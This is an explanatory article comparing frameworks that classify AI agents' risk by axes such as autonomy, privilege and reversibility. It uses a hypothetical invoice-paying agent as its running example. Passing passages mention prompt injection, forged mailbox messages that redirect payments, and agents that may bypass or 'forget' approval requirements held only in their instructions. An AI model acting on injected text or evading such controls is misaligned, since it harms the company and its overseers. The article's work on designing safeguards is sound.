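# Classifying the Risk of AI Agents: Why Frameworks Keep Adding Axes

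## What it means to classify an agent's risk

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. A tool is software the system uses to look something up or change something outside itself, such as a web browser or a payment service. In this sense, a system that opens a supplier's email, finds the matching order and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a letter to the supplier is not.

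Definitions of agents differ in their details. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, bases its definition of "agentic AI" on the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It applies the term to systems that have defined goals, make plans, use tools to act in multiple steps, and need minimal human intervention once someone has set the objectives. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for groups of coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it over long periods.

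A risk classification sorts agents into a few tiers, and the organisation that runs it attaches required safeguards to each tier.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical agent pays a company's supplier invoices. It reads the shared mailbox where they arrive and the company's accounting database. It makes payments of up to 5,000 euros without approval and asks a person to approve larger ones. It makes 40 payments an hour, averaging 1,000 euros each, and keeps notes on suppliers between sessions. Staff check the payments at the end of each eight-hour day, when they can recover about half of any money sent wrongly.

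On an ordinary day, 320 payments worth 320,000 euros leave the account before anyone checks them. If all of them were wrong, the company would recover 160,000 euros and lose the rest. The approval limit offers limited protection because it applies to each payment and doesn't cap the daily total. An agent that made 320 payments of exactly 5,000 euros could send 1.6 million euros in a day without having to ask for approval.

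### Why organisations use tiers

A company with several hundred AI agents has to decide who must approve each one before it goes live, which safeguards it needs and how often to audit it. It cannot work through each case from scratch. Regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. According to the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), they want oversight where it is most needed, without needless hurdles elsewhere, but nobody can assess every possible use in advance, so it makes sense to group uses into a small number of risk levels. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act had four levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal).

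Inside a company, an agent's risk tier determines which controls it needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a recent scheme for agents that companies build themselves, requires documentation and audit logs at the lowest tier, a kill switch and closer monitoring at the middle tier, and validation by an outside party at the top tier. Rating a dangerous agent too low can leave it without a kill switch, while rating a harmless one too high can make a team pay for outside validation it doesn't need. After a few unnecessary validations, the team will probably start treating classification as a formality.

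### How ratings become a tier

An assessor rates the agent on one or more axes. An axis, which some frameworks call a "dimension" or "factor", is a single property, such as autonomy. Each axis has ordered values called levels. For reversibility, Liu and colleagues use three levels: fully reversible, partially reversible, and irreversible or cascading. The invoice agent is rated partially reversible because half the money can be recovered. A combining rule then turns the ratings on all the axes into one tier, for instance by averaging them or taking the highest. Some of these rules are more defensible than others because the levels are ordinal, meaning that "high" is more than "medium" but by an unknown amount.

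Here are seven axes, with the facts of the invoice agent that bear on each.

| Axis | What the assessor rates | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the agent decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step | Pays alone up to 5,000 euros, asks above that |
| Privilege | What the agent may read, change or spend | Shared mailbox, accounting database, company money |
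| Blast radius | How many systems, people or how much money a failure could affect | 320,000 euros on an ordinary day |
| Reversibility | Whether, and at what cost, people can undo its actions | About half the money comes back |
| Speed | How many consequential actions it takes in a given time, compared with how fast people can notice and stop it | 40 payments an hour, one check a day |
| Persistence | What it carries over between sessions | Notes on suppliers |
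| Control | The means people have to watch, limit, stop or correct it | Approval above 5,000 euros, end-of-day check |

Autonomy alone is not enough to classify an agent's risk. An agent that files newsletters into folders without ever consulting anyone is more autonomous than the invoice agent, but a company would have no good reason to put it in a higher tier. Rating blast radius as well separates the two. But every further axis needs a definition and information that somebody has to find, and it gives assessors one more thing to disagree about. Axes can also overlap. The 5,000-euro limit appears in the table under both autonomy and control, so an assessor who rates both counts it twice.

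### Likelihood, severity and safeguards

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose the agent makes 320 payments a day and sends one in a thousand to the wrong account. An error then happens about every third day and costs around 500 euros after recovery, so the average loss is 160 euros a day. Now suppose instead that the agent works perfectly except on one day in a thousand, when a forged message in the mailbox makes it send every payment to the wrong account. That day costs 160,000 euros, and the average loss is again 160 euros a day. A classification that kept only the product of likelihood and severity would rate these two risks the same, even though the first is a nuisance and the second may leave the company with trouble paying wages.

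Nobody knows the probability that a given agent will pay a forged invoice next month. Largely for this reason, frameworks use axes, which are properties that assessors can observe and rate as stand-ins for likelihood and severity. Blast radius and reversibility mostly affect severity. Autonomy and speed affect both, because a fast, unsupervised agent has more chances to go wrong and can do more harm before someone steps in.

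Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. On the invoice agent's worst ordinary day, the inherent loss is 320,000 euros, and the end-of-day check leaves a residual loss of 160,000. If staff checked every hour, at most 40,000 euros would go out between checks at the average payment size, which would lower the residual loss without changing the inherent one.

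It matters whether the tier is based on inherent risk or on residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards. If the tier determines the required safeguards and the assessor rates residual risk, a well-guarded agent lands in a low tier, which no longer requires the safeguards that lowered its risk. Rating inherent risk avoids this problem, but then a team can't lower its agent's tier by adding safeguards.

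The line between the two is also harder to draw than the definitions suggest. The 5,000-euro limit, for example, could be treated as part of the agent or as a safeguard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. On that view, the limit is part of the agent's design and should be considered when rating inherent risk. An auditor who finds the same limit on a list of financial controls will leave it out of the inherent rating. Both approaches are reasonable, but they will produce different tiers for the same agent unless the classification specifies in advance how to treat such limits.

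### Older scales, and how they split

Engineers were rating automation long before language models could use tools, and they began with a single scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, describes ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

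The invoice agent works at more than one level of the scale. Above 5,000 euros it works at level 5. Below that it works at level 7, or at level 8 if staff see the payments only when they ask for the list. The scale also does not account for how much money is involved or for the notes the agent keeps.

Much of this misfit comes from applying the scale more broadly than it was meant to be. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, note that the original was a three-page table whose title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers condensed it to ten lines and applied it to whole systems. Sheridan remarked afterwards that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in order of autonomy. A computer that only fetches options seems less autonomous than one that chooses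 among them, but if it filters the options and the person has no other way to see them, it is not obvious who is deciding. It would be just as unclear with an invoice agent that needed approval for every payment but chose which invoices to put forward. Johnson and colleagues recommend thinking about autonomy along several task-specific dimensions.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) had by then split the scale by separating types of automation from levels of automation. They distinguished four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can set the level of each separately. For an invoice of 8,000 euros, the agent gathers the information, analyses it and makes the transfer by itself, but a person makes the decision. A single number for the whole process would not show which step involves a person. Johnson and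 colleagues thought this was still not enough, because the four types leave out how the people and the machine depend on each other.

The best-known automation scale today is the one for cars in SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first issued in 2014. It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation), which depend on the roles the designers intended for the human user, the automation system and the rest of the vehicle. A driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 system therefore still has the role of driver. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels, points out that the standard itself describes them as "assigned, rather than measured" and as reflecting the manufacturer's design intent. A level describes the intended division of work and is not evidence of how well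 the car drives.

The SAE level also doesn't indicate where the car can drive. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, note that one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive itself at night while another may not. By their account, Levels 4 and 5 differ only in that a Level 4 system may work only under certain conditions, so the top of the scale already included operating conditions as a second property. They kept the SAE level as a measure of responsibility and added two axes, one for operating conditions (country, road type, weather, speed and so on) and one for technical readiness.

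Others have proposed different repairs to the same scale. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed replacing it with four axes: whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether hands must be on the wheel, whether there is a driver, and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe state. Betz and colleagues object that this still omits operating conditions and readiness. Chen and colleagues, whose work they review, kept the scale and divided Level 4 into five sub-levels by type of road. The sub-levels are in effect a new axis, even though they are formally part of the old scale.

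By February 2022 the OECD had a framework for classifying AI systems in general, with five dimensions: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output. These dimensions contain 37 criteria, one of which is autonomy of action, with four levels. A system with no autonomy cannot act on its own recommendations or output. With low autonomy it acts only if a human agrees, with medium autonomy it acts unless a human vetoes, and with high autonomy it acts with no human involvement. The invoice agent has low autonomy for payments above 5,000 euros and high autonomy for those below, because the smaller payments are checked only after the money has gone, when it is too late for a veto.

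The OECD tested its framework by asking the public to classify example systems, and 151 people each classified one of seven. The survey offered three possible answers for a system's level of autonomy, and on average only 56% of responses agreed. Respondents were more consistent about who a system affects and its economic setting than about its technical characteristics, which they often lacked information about. The OECD kept the criteria that drew inconsistent answers but marked them as usable only where objective and consistent information exists.

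All this describes a system without assigning it a risk tier. The OECD left risk assessment to later work, along with the question of how to combine criteria that may depend on one another. It also left out safeguards, although its autonomy criterion covers the role humans play, and most people would count required human approval of a payment as a safeguard.

In one worked example, the OECD's experts rated GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as low in autonomy, while noting that most of its functionality would depend on the final application. That rating no longer holds once someone connects a language model to a mailbox and a payment service, even if the model itself is unchanged. When the OECD addressed agents in 2026, it suggested that future typologies could distinguish them by level of autonomy, degree of adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact.

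## What the published frameworks measure

Seven frameworks published between November 2025 and October 2026 rate AI agents or their risks on four to twelve axes each. The number varies partly because the frameworks inform different decisions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) mainly concerns AI that a company buys from a vendor. An assessor asks what the worst outcome would be if the system made a mistake or someone misused it, rates the system on four axes, and places it in a low, medium or high tier. The tier determines how many of the alliance's about 240 AI controls the company applies, and how strictly. ARC, from Liu and colleagues, serves much the same purpose for agents that a company builds itself, but uses twelve axes.

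*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also sorts AI systems, including agents, into three tiers, but its tiers determine who may use a system. Anyone may use a Tier 1 system, even anonymously. Only vetted organisations may use a Tier 3 system, and the provider records what they do with it. Toh and Jain want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign systems to tiers.

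The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors for an organisation to weigh when deciding whether to give a task to an agent, since software that follows fixed rules may do the job better. The framework does not define its own tiers.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, covers describing an agent before an organisation adopts it. In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen compares this description to a résumé and lists seven dimensions for it. In Larsen's example, a robot vacuum cleaner has low authority and medium autonomy and works in a simple environment. A personal assistant that accesses sensitive data on several platforms needs much more scrutiny.

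The last two frameworks rate something other than the agent. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), rates a security flaw. It raises the flaw's ordinary severity score according to ten properties of the surrounding agent, so that a security team can decide what to fix first. In OWASP's example, the flaw is SQL injection, which lets an attacker run their own commands on a database. It is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

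*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Nvidia and the security company Lakera, sets priorities among kinds of risk, such as an agent choosing the wrong tool or an attacker corrupting its memory.

The table gives the latest version of each framework.

| Framework | Date | Axes | Users and their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
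| Cloud Security Alliance (CBRA) | 12 November 2025 | 4: system criticality, autonomy, access permissions, impact radius | Security, risk and audit leaders choosing controls, mainly for vendors' AI |
| Ghosh and colleagues | November 2025 | 5: autonomy, blast radius, deployment prevalence, maturity of detection or mitigation, cost of remediation | Engineering, policy, security and governance teams deciding which risks to tackle first |
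| World Economic Forum | 27 November 2025 | 7: function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case, environment | Organisations deciding how closely to oversee an agent they plan to adopt |
| OWASP (AIVSS v0.8) | 19 March 2026 | 10: autonomy, tools, natural-language interface, contextual awareness, non-determinism, opacity, persistence, dynamic identity, multi-agent interactions, self-modification | Security teams deciding which flaws to fix first |
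| IMDA (v1.5) | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | 10: domain and use case, sensitive data, external systems (twice), scope of actions, reversibility, autonomy, task complexity, outside provider, system complexity | Organisations deciding whether a task suits an agent |
| Liu and colleagues (ARC) | 13 July 2026 | 12: autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling, action authority, system reach, blast radius, persistence, reversibility, control authority, data sensitivity, aggregation risk, data egress paths | Governance staff, risk officers, developers and regulators choosing controls for agents built in-house |
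| Toh and Jain (MAIAM) | September 2026, posted in October | 4: capability, autonomy, domain consequence, usage and safety | Regulating bodies deciding who may have access |

In ARC, temporal coupling refers to whether one action sets off others, so that errors build up. Aggregation risk is the harm that comes from accumulating information, such as when an agent combines scraps from many sessions and infers something nobody told it. Data egress paths are the routes by which data can leave. "Control authority" is the most misleading name, because it refers to the agent's control over other agents, not people's control over the agent. Ratings range from low for an agent that works alone to high for one that directs a fleet of agents. In AIVSS, dynamic identity means that an agent can take on different users' roles or permissions while it runs.

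### Short lists can cover a lot

CBRA has four axes to ARC's twelve, but aggregation risk is the only ARC axis without a clear counterpart in CBRA's definitions. CBRA's autonomy axis includes long-lived memory and the ability to launch other agents, which ARC rates separately. Its access permissions axis covers how sensitive the data are and whether the system can move them between security zones. Its impact radius axis covers how easily people can roll back a change and whether one failure sets off others.

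The main difference is how much a later reader can learn from the ratings. Under ARC, an assessor rates the invoice agent's notes on suppliers separately, and the rating is high because the memory is long-term. Under CBRA, the notes raise the autonomy rating and the 5,000-euro approval limit lowers it, so someone who later reads "medium" can't tell what went into it. The Cloud Security Alliance partly makes up for this by telling assessors to record their reasons and keep the four separate ratings, since two vendors with the same overall score can be risky in very different ways.

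The other frameworks also differ in how they cover the notes. OWASP has a separate factor for persistence, and memory that lasts across sessions gets the full score on it. IMDA covers memory under access to sensitive data, where the risk is higher if the agent can store such data between sessions. Supplier bank details would probably count as sensitive. The notes have no obvious place in the World Economic Forum's list, Toh and Jain's list, or the five considerations that Ghosh and colleagues name, although Ghosh and colleagues discuss memory among the risks they rank.

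A short list of axes may omit a property or include it under another name, and readers can tell which only by checking the definitions. The number of axes is therefore a poor guide to how much information an assessor has to gather.

### How Singapore's list grew

Singapore's agentic AI framework is the clearest case of a framework adding factors. The country's digital minister launched version 1.0 on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In that version, IMDA listed eight factors, five that affect how bad a failure would be and three that affect how likely it is. Version 1.5, released four months later, listed ten. IMDA kept the same purpose and format, so comparing the two versions shows growth more reliably than comparing unrelated frameworks.

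| Factor | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | How much error the setting tolerates | Adds how many business processes depend on the agent and how critical they are |
| Access to sensitive data | Whether the agent has it | Adds persistent memory |
| Access to external systems (severity) | Whether the agent has it | Same |
| Scope of actions | Reading or writing, few tools or many | Nearly the same |
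| Reversibility | Whether people can easily undo changes | Adds knock-on obligations, such as a signed contract |
| Autonomy | Whether the agent plans its own workflow or follows a set procedure | Same |
| Task complexity | Number of steps and depth of analysis | Same |
| Access to external systems (likelihood) | Exposure to outside systems, and who maintains them | Same |
| Outside provider | Not listed | Whether another party supplies or runs the agent |
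| System complexity | Not listed | Multiple agents, feedback loops and combinations of other factors |

IMDA says that version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The two additions could matter a good deal for the invoice agent. Unlike the January list, the May list covers whether the company built the agent or rented it from a vendor who wouldn't explain how it worked, and whether the agent worked alone or passed invoices back and forth with two others.

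Much of the growth happened inside existing rows, so counting rows doesn't reveal it. Persistent memory, for example, has its own axis in AIVSS and ARC, but in the Singapore list it is an added sentence under sensitive data.

The new row for system complexity also overlaps with older ones. IMDA notes that a combination of the other factors, such as complex tasks with greater autonomy, can make a system complex. An assessor who follows that definition will count autonomy both in its own row and under system complexity.

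### Why the counts differ

Access to external systems appears twice in both versions of the Singapore list. It affects severity because an agent connected to outside services can leak data to them or overwhelm them with requests. It affects likelihood because outside content can carry a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. IMDA's layout makes sense because these are different concerns. Since the repeated entry adds one row to each version, the list grew from eight rows to ten, but from seven distinct properties to nine.

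ARC's total also depends on what is counted. Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions, including autonomy, and then have the user pick an autonomy level on a separate five-step scale, which also affects the tier. That makes thirteen ratings. A further checklist of seven risk factors, including financial transactions and the handling of personal data, influences which controls ARC recommends but not the tier. Including the checklist brings the total to twenty, without the extra questions for coding assistants.

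Larsen lists seven dimensions for the World Economic Forum paper, but the Forum itself summarises the classification as covering four (role, autonomy, predictability and context). If an axis must have ordered levels, five of Larsen's seven count. The other two, function and use case, describe an agent without rating it. For example, "paying invoices" is not a higher or lower function than "answering customers".

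Toh and Jain's framework has a similar but smaller problem. Its first three axes concern what a system can do and where. The fourth combines the developer's declared purpose for the system with the evidence that it is safe, and these could be separate axes in a stricter framework.

### Whether the number is rising

The view that frameworks keep adding axes has some support. Singapore's list grew. ARC came out eight months after CBRA with a similar purpose and twelve axes, three times as many as CBRA. Liu and colleagues cite CBRA as earlier work. They developed the twelve axes by combining ideas from the governance frameworks they had selected, a method that naturally produces long lists.

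OWASP's AIVSS already had ten factors in 2025. TrustThink's catalogue entry, *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025), dates version 0.5 to 30 July of that year, before any of the seven frameworks in the table reached its current form. That version included goal-driven planning, the capacity to make and carry out plans with several steps. By version 0.8, OWASP had dropped that factor and added reliance on natural-language instructions, keeping the total at ten. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) announced version 0.8 the following March. Having ten factors also suits the formula, which gives each factor at most one point and divides the sum by ten.

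A second, much shorter rating method is being developed for the same project. *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, sorts agents into copilots, specialists and prime movers. The assessor answers three questions: how much power the agent has to execute actions, how far it adapts to its surroundings, and how predictable it is. A table then gives the result for each of the 27 possible combinations of answers.

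The three questions are broken down into smaller ones. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* includes ratings for self-modification and for goal-driven planning, the factor that OWASP dropped, and its *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation* includes one for the use of memory. CERT/CC recommends working through the smaller questions, but an assessor may skip them and answer the three directly. Whether the scheme is evidence against growth in the number of axes depends on whether one counts the three questions or the smaller ones.

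Two-axis schemes are still appearing too. In June 2026 OWASP published a model for checking whether a company's governance keeps up with the agents it uses. As Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) explains, one axis has six levels for the type of deployment, from tools employees use without permission to agents the company builds itself. The other has four levels for the maturity of the company's governance. A grid shows in red where a company runs agents that its governance can't handle. Half of the model concerns the company, so using it differs from rating an agent's risk, but both address whether the safeguards match the agent.

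Companies can also shorten a long list for their own use. IMDA's May version includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company that used an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent deals with the user directly and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The remaining 10%, including security changes, are off limits to the agent.

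Three questions were probably enough for Dayos because it was sorting tasks for a single agent. The agent's memory and supplier never varied, so an axis for persistence or outside provision would have given every request the same rating. Those axes would be more useful to a company comparing several hundred different agents.

Ten dated lists appear here, counting each version separately and including OWASP's two-axis model. The four from 2025 average 6.5 axes and the six from 2026 average 7.7. Without ARC, the 2026 average is 6.8, so one long list accounts for most of the rise. Ten lists with different purposes are too few to establish a trend, and any trend would also depend on the starting point, since the OECD's 37 criteria, from 2022, outnumber the axes on any list here. Toh and Jain used four axes in October 2026, three months after ARC.

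The evidence supports the narrower claim that individual lists can grow when their users send in comments, and that combining other people's lists produces a long one. Meanwhile, other authors keep starting again with a handful of axes.

### Axes that recur and axes that appear once

The next table shows how often each of ten properties occurs in the seven frameworks, either as a separate axis or within the definition of another. Some cases are debatable. For example, the "cost of remediation" that Ghosh and colleagues mention could be read as a form of reversibility, but the table leaves it out because it seems to refer to the cost of dealing with a risk rather than undoing an action.

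| Property | Frameworks with a separate axis | Frameworks that include it in another axis |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7 | 0 |
| Privilege | 5 | 2 |
| Domain or business importance | 4 | 0 |
| Blast radius | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 1 |
| Work with other agents | 2 | 3 |
| Control | 1 | 5 |
| Speed | 0 | 1 |

Autonomy is the only property with a separate axis in all seven frameworks, though privilege comes close. The frameworks don't all mean the same thing by autonomy. For OWASP, it depends on whether the agent can commit an action without human approval. For IMDA, it depends on whether the agent decides its own workflow or follows a procedure. If the invoice agent follows a fixed checklist for every invoice, it has little autonomy by IMDA's definition but a lot by OWASP's, because it makes real payments without approval.

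By contrast, only Ghosh and colleagues list control separately, as the maturity of detection or mitigation. Five other frameworks include it elsewhere, usually under autonomy. ARC's autonomy axis, for example, explicitly rates human supervision. Including control in another axis makes double counting the 5,000-euro limit less likely, because there is only one place to record it, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a low autonomy rating reflects an agent that can do little or one that is well supervised. OWASP partly avoids this problem by keeping a separate adjustment for safeguards outside its ten factors.

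Many of the axes that appear in only one framework reflect that framework's purpose. Only Toh and Jain rate capability, which they estimate from the computing power used in training, benchmark results and tests for dangerous abilities. A regulator deciding who may have a system needs to know what it could do in anyone's hands, while a company that already uses an agent for invoices cares more about what the agent can access. Only IMDA has a factor for outside providers. CBRA has little need for one because its main use is assessing vendors.

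The factors that only OWASP includes, such as self-modification and dynamic identity, would interest an attacker. Those unique to ARC are mostly about data, with separate axes for accumulating it and disclosing it. An organisation whose agent pays invoices and can email people outside the company might well want the disclosure axis, but it would struggle to find a reason to include all of these factors.

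Surprisingly, none of the seven frameworks has a separate axis for speed, although the Cloud Security Alliance mentions rate limits in its definitions of autonomy and impact radius. In its May version, IMDA warns that agents make decisions too fast for people to catch unauthorised actions in time, but the warning is in a passage on systemic risks and didn't lead to a new factor. ARC includes real-time decision-making in its seven-item checklist, but the checklist has no effect on the tier. If the invoice agent made 400 payments an hour instead of 40, 3.2 million euros would leave the account before the end-of-day check instead of 320,000, and the agent could still get the same twelve ratings.

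## Separating autonomy from privilege

Suppose the company decides that its invoice agent is too risky. It could remove the agent's access to the payment service, so that the agent prepares payments and a person makes them, or it could keep the access and have a person approve every payment. Either way, a person should have to agree before money leaves the account. But an attacker who takes over an agent without payment access can't pay anyone. If the agent keeps its access, preventing such a payment depends on the approval step working. IMDA recommends building that step into the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that exists only in its instructions.

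Taking away an agent's access lowers its privilege, and requiring approval for its actions lowers its autonomy. A single scale from "a person does everything" to "the agent does everything" would show either change as a step down, so someone reading the new rating couldn't tell which one the company had made.

People still propose single scales, such as the six-level one Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance suggested in January 2026. At Level 2, a person approves a plan, such as reorganising a program's code, and the agent then makes dozens of changes without asking again. The level is the same whether the code belongs to a test program or a payroll system.

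### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang measure autonomy by how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. The user is the person or other agent that makes the original request. Each of the five levels is named after the role left to the user.

Feng and colleagues sketch one agent at all five levels to show that the level doesn't depend on the agent's abilities. The agent always has the same AI model, computer, and tools for operating programs, browsing the web, running code and writing documents. It also always gets the same request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical invoice agent at each level.

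| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the research request | An invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Fills in a payment form when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time | Handles domestic invoices while a clerk handles foreign ones |
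| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views; the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over | Asks which suppliers matter most when cash is short, then plans the payments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Pays small invoices and asks about large ones |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the logs and switch it off | Pays every invoice, whatever the amount |

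The invoice agent is at Level 4. This is tidier than the older automation scales, which put it at two levels at once, but Level 4 is broad. The agent would be at Level 4 whether its approval limit were 50 euros, where a person would probably see nearly every payment, or 500,000 euros, where a person would see almost none.

Levels 3 and 4 can also be hard to tell apart, since agents at both stop to ask questions. In the research example, the Level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. An assessor would have to watch the agent work, or at least read its messages, to know which it does.

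### Autonomy as a design choice

If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues hold, it needn't rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can safely run unsupervised if its task is simple enough. Their sketch of one agent at five levels of autonomy shows that autonomy can in principle vary separately from capability, though it isn't an experiment.

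Some evidence from real use supports this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, as one would expect if people were gradually handing over bigger tasks. The support is modest because the number of users was growing quickly, and a faster model can finish the same work sooner, so the length of a run is only a rough measure of autonomy.

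The same data suggest that the developer alone does not determine an agent's autonomy. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. An assessor who rated only the default setting would be wrong about all of those sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so counting approvals alone would make them look less attentive than they are. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product.

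The test of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose has a further problem. The evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks to do without help. If it succeeds, it is at Level 5. If it fails, the evaluator gives it more and more help until it reaches a chosen success rate, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because its developers built it to wait for approval or because it isn't good enough at the task. A better model could therefore raise an agent's measured level without any change to its design, which brings capability back into the rating.

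### Privilege as a second axis

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends largely on the agent's tools, so it is close to privilege. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but can do sums all day with nobody watching has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools has more agency but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

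IMDA calls privilege "action-space" and plots it against autonomy in a grid, using software-engineering agents as examples.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them; can't change files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
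| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults; can't change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

On a single scale, the agent that only lists files belongs at the bottom and the one that releases its own code belongs at the top. The other two are harder to order. The agent that diagnoses faults works freely but can't break anything, although it might read a file full of passwords. The agent that needs approval could do much more damage if a tired reviewer agreed to the wrong change. Which of the two is riskier depends on what is in the files the first can read and how carefully the reviewer checks the second's changes.

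IMDA's list of risk factors also separates the two properties, with the scope of an agent's actions affecting how bad a failure would be and autonomy affecting how likely one is. Autonomy affects severity too, but the distinction is still a good reason to keep the ratings apart. If the company gave the invoice agent access to a second bank account, the agent's mistakes would be no more frequent but could cost more.

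The grid still combines two constraints on its autonomy axis, because an agent is placed in the "less autonomy" row if it either follows a fixed procedure or needs approval at each step. These constraints don't protect the company equally well. A checklist makes the invoice agent more predictable, but it won't stop a payment to a forged account if the forgery passes every item on the list.

Action-space can also be difficult to rate. For most agents, an assessor can read through the list of tools and permissions. But IMDA points out that a computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing. An assessor learns very little from its list of tools, which has only one entry.

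### AWS's four scopes

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 21 November 2025, defines agency as the range of actions an agent may take and autonomy as how independently it decides and acts. AWS states that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. It then recombines the two properties by sorting agents into four scopes, using an agent that arranges meetings as the example.

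| Scope | Agency | Autonomy | The calendar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | None | None | Finds free times when asked, and the user books the meeting |
| 2: Prescribed agency | Limited | Limited | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves |
| 3: Supervised agency | High | High | Chooses a time and books it without asking |
| 4: Full agency | Full | Full | Sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time although nobody asked it to |

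Agency and autonomy each have four levels, and the two ratings rise together, so the scopes cover four of the 16 possible combinations. The scope determines the controls an agent needs in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. For instance, a Scope 1 agent needs local activity logs, while a Scope 4 agent needs continuous logging of its behaviour and automated links between related incidents.

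The Cloud Security Alliance published a critique 25 days later, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025). It argues that the single progression mixes up whether an agent can read or write data with how closely people oversee it. One example is an agent that looks for fraud in a company's payment systems. It analyses millions of transactions a day and opens investigations by itself, but it can't block a payment or change an account. Its read-only access matches Scope 1, but that scope is for agents that a person starts and that follow a fixed path. Scope 4 matches its independence but is for agents with comprehensive access to systems.

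Huang is right about this agent, which has no proper place in the matrix. The safeguards Huang suggests for it show why that matters, because they all concern reading. Examples are a limit of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records.

The critique is weaker for an agent that can write but needs approval for each change, because AWS's Scope 2 covers systems that can make changes only after a person agrees. But Scope 2 doesn't distinguish agents by how much they could change. It includes both an agent that needs approval to edit one calendar and an agent that needs approval to edit every database in the company, although a careless approval would do far more damage with the second.

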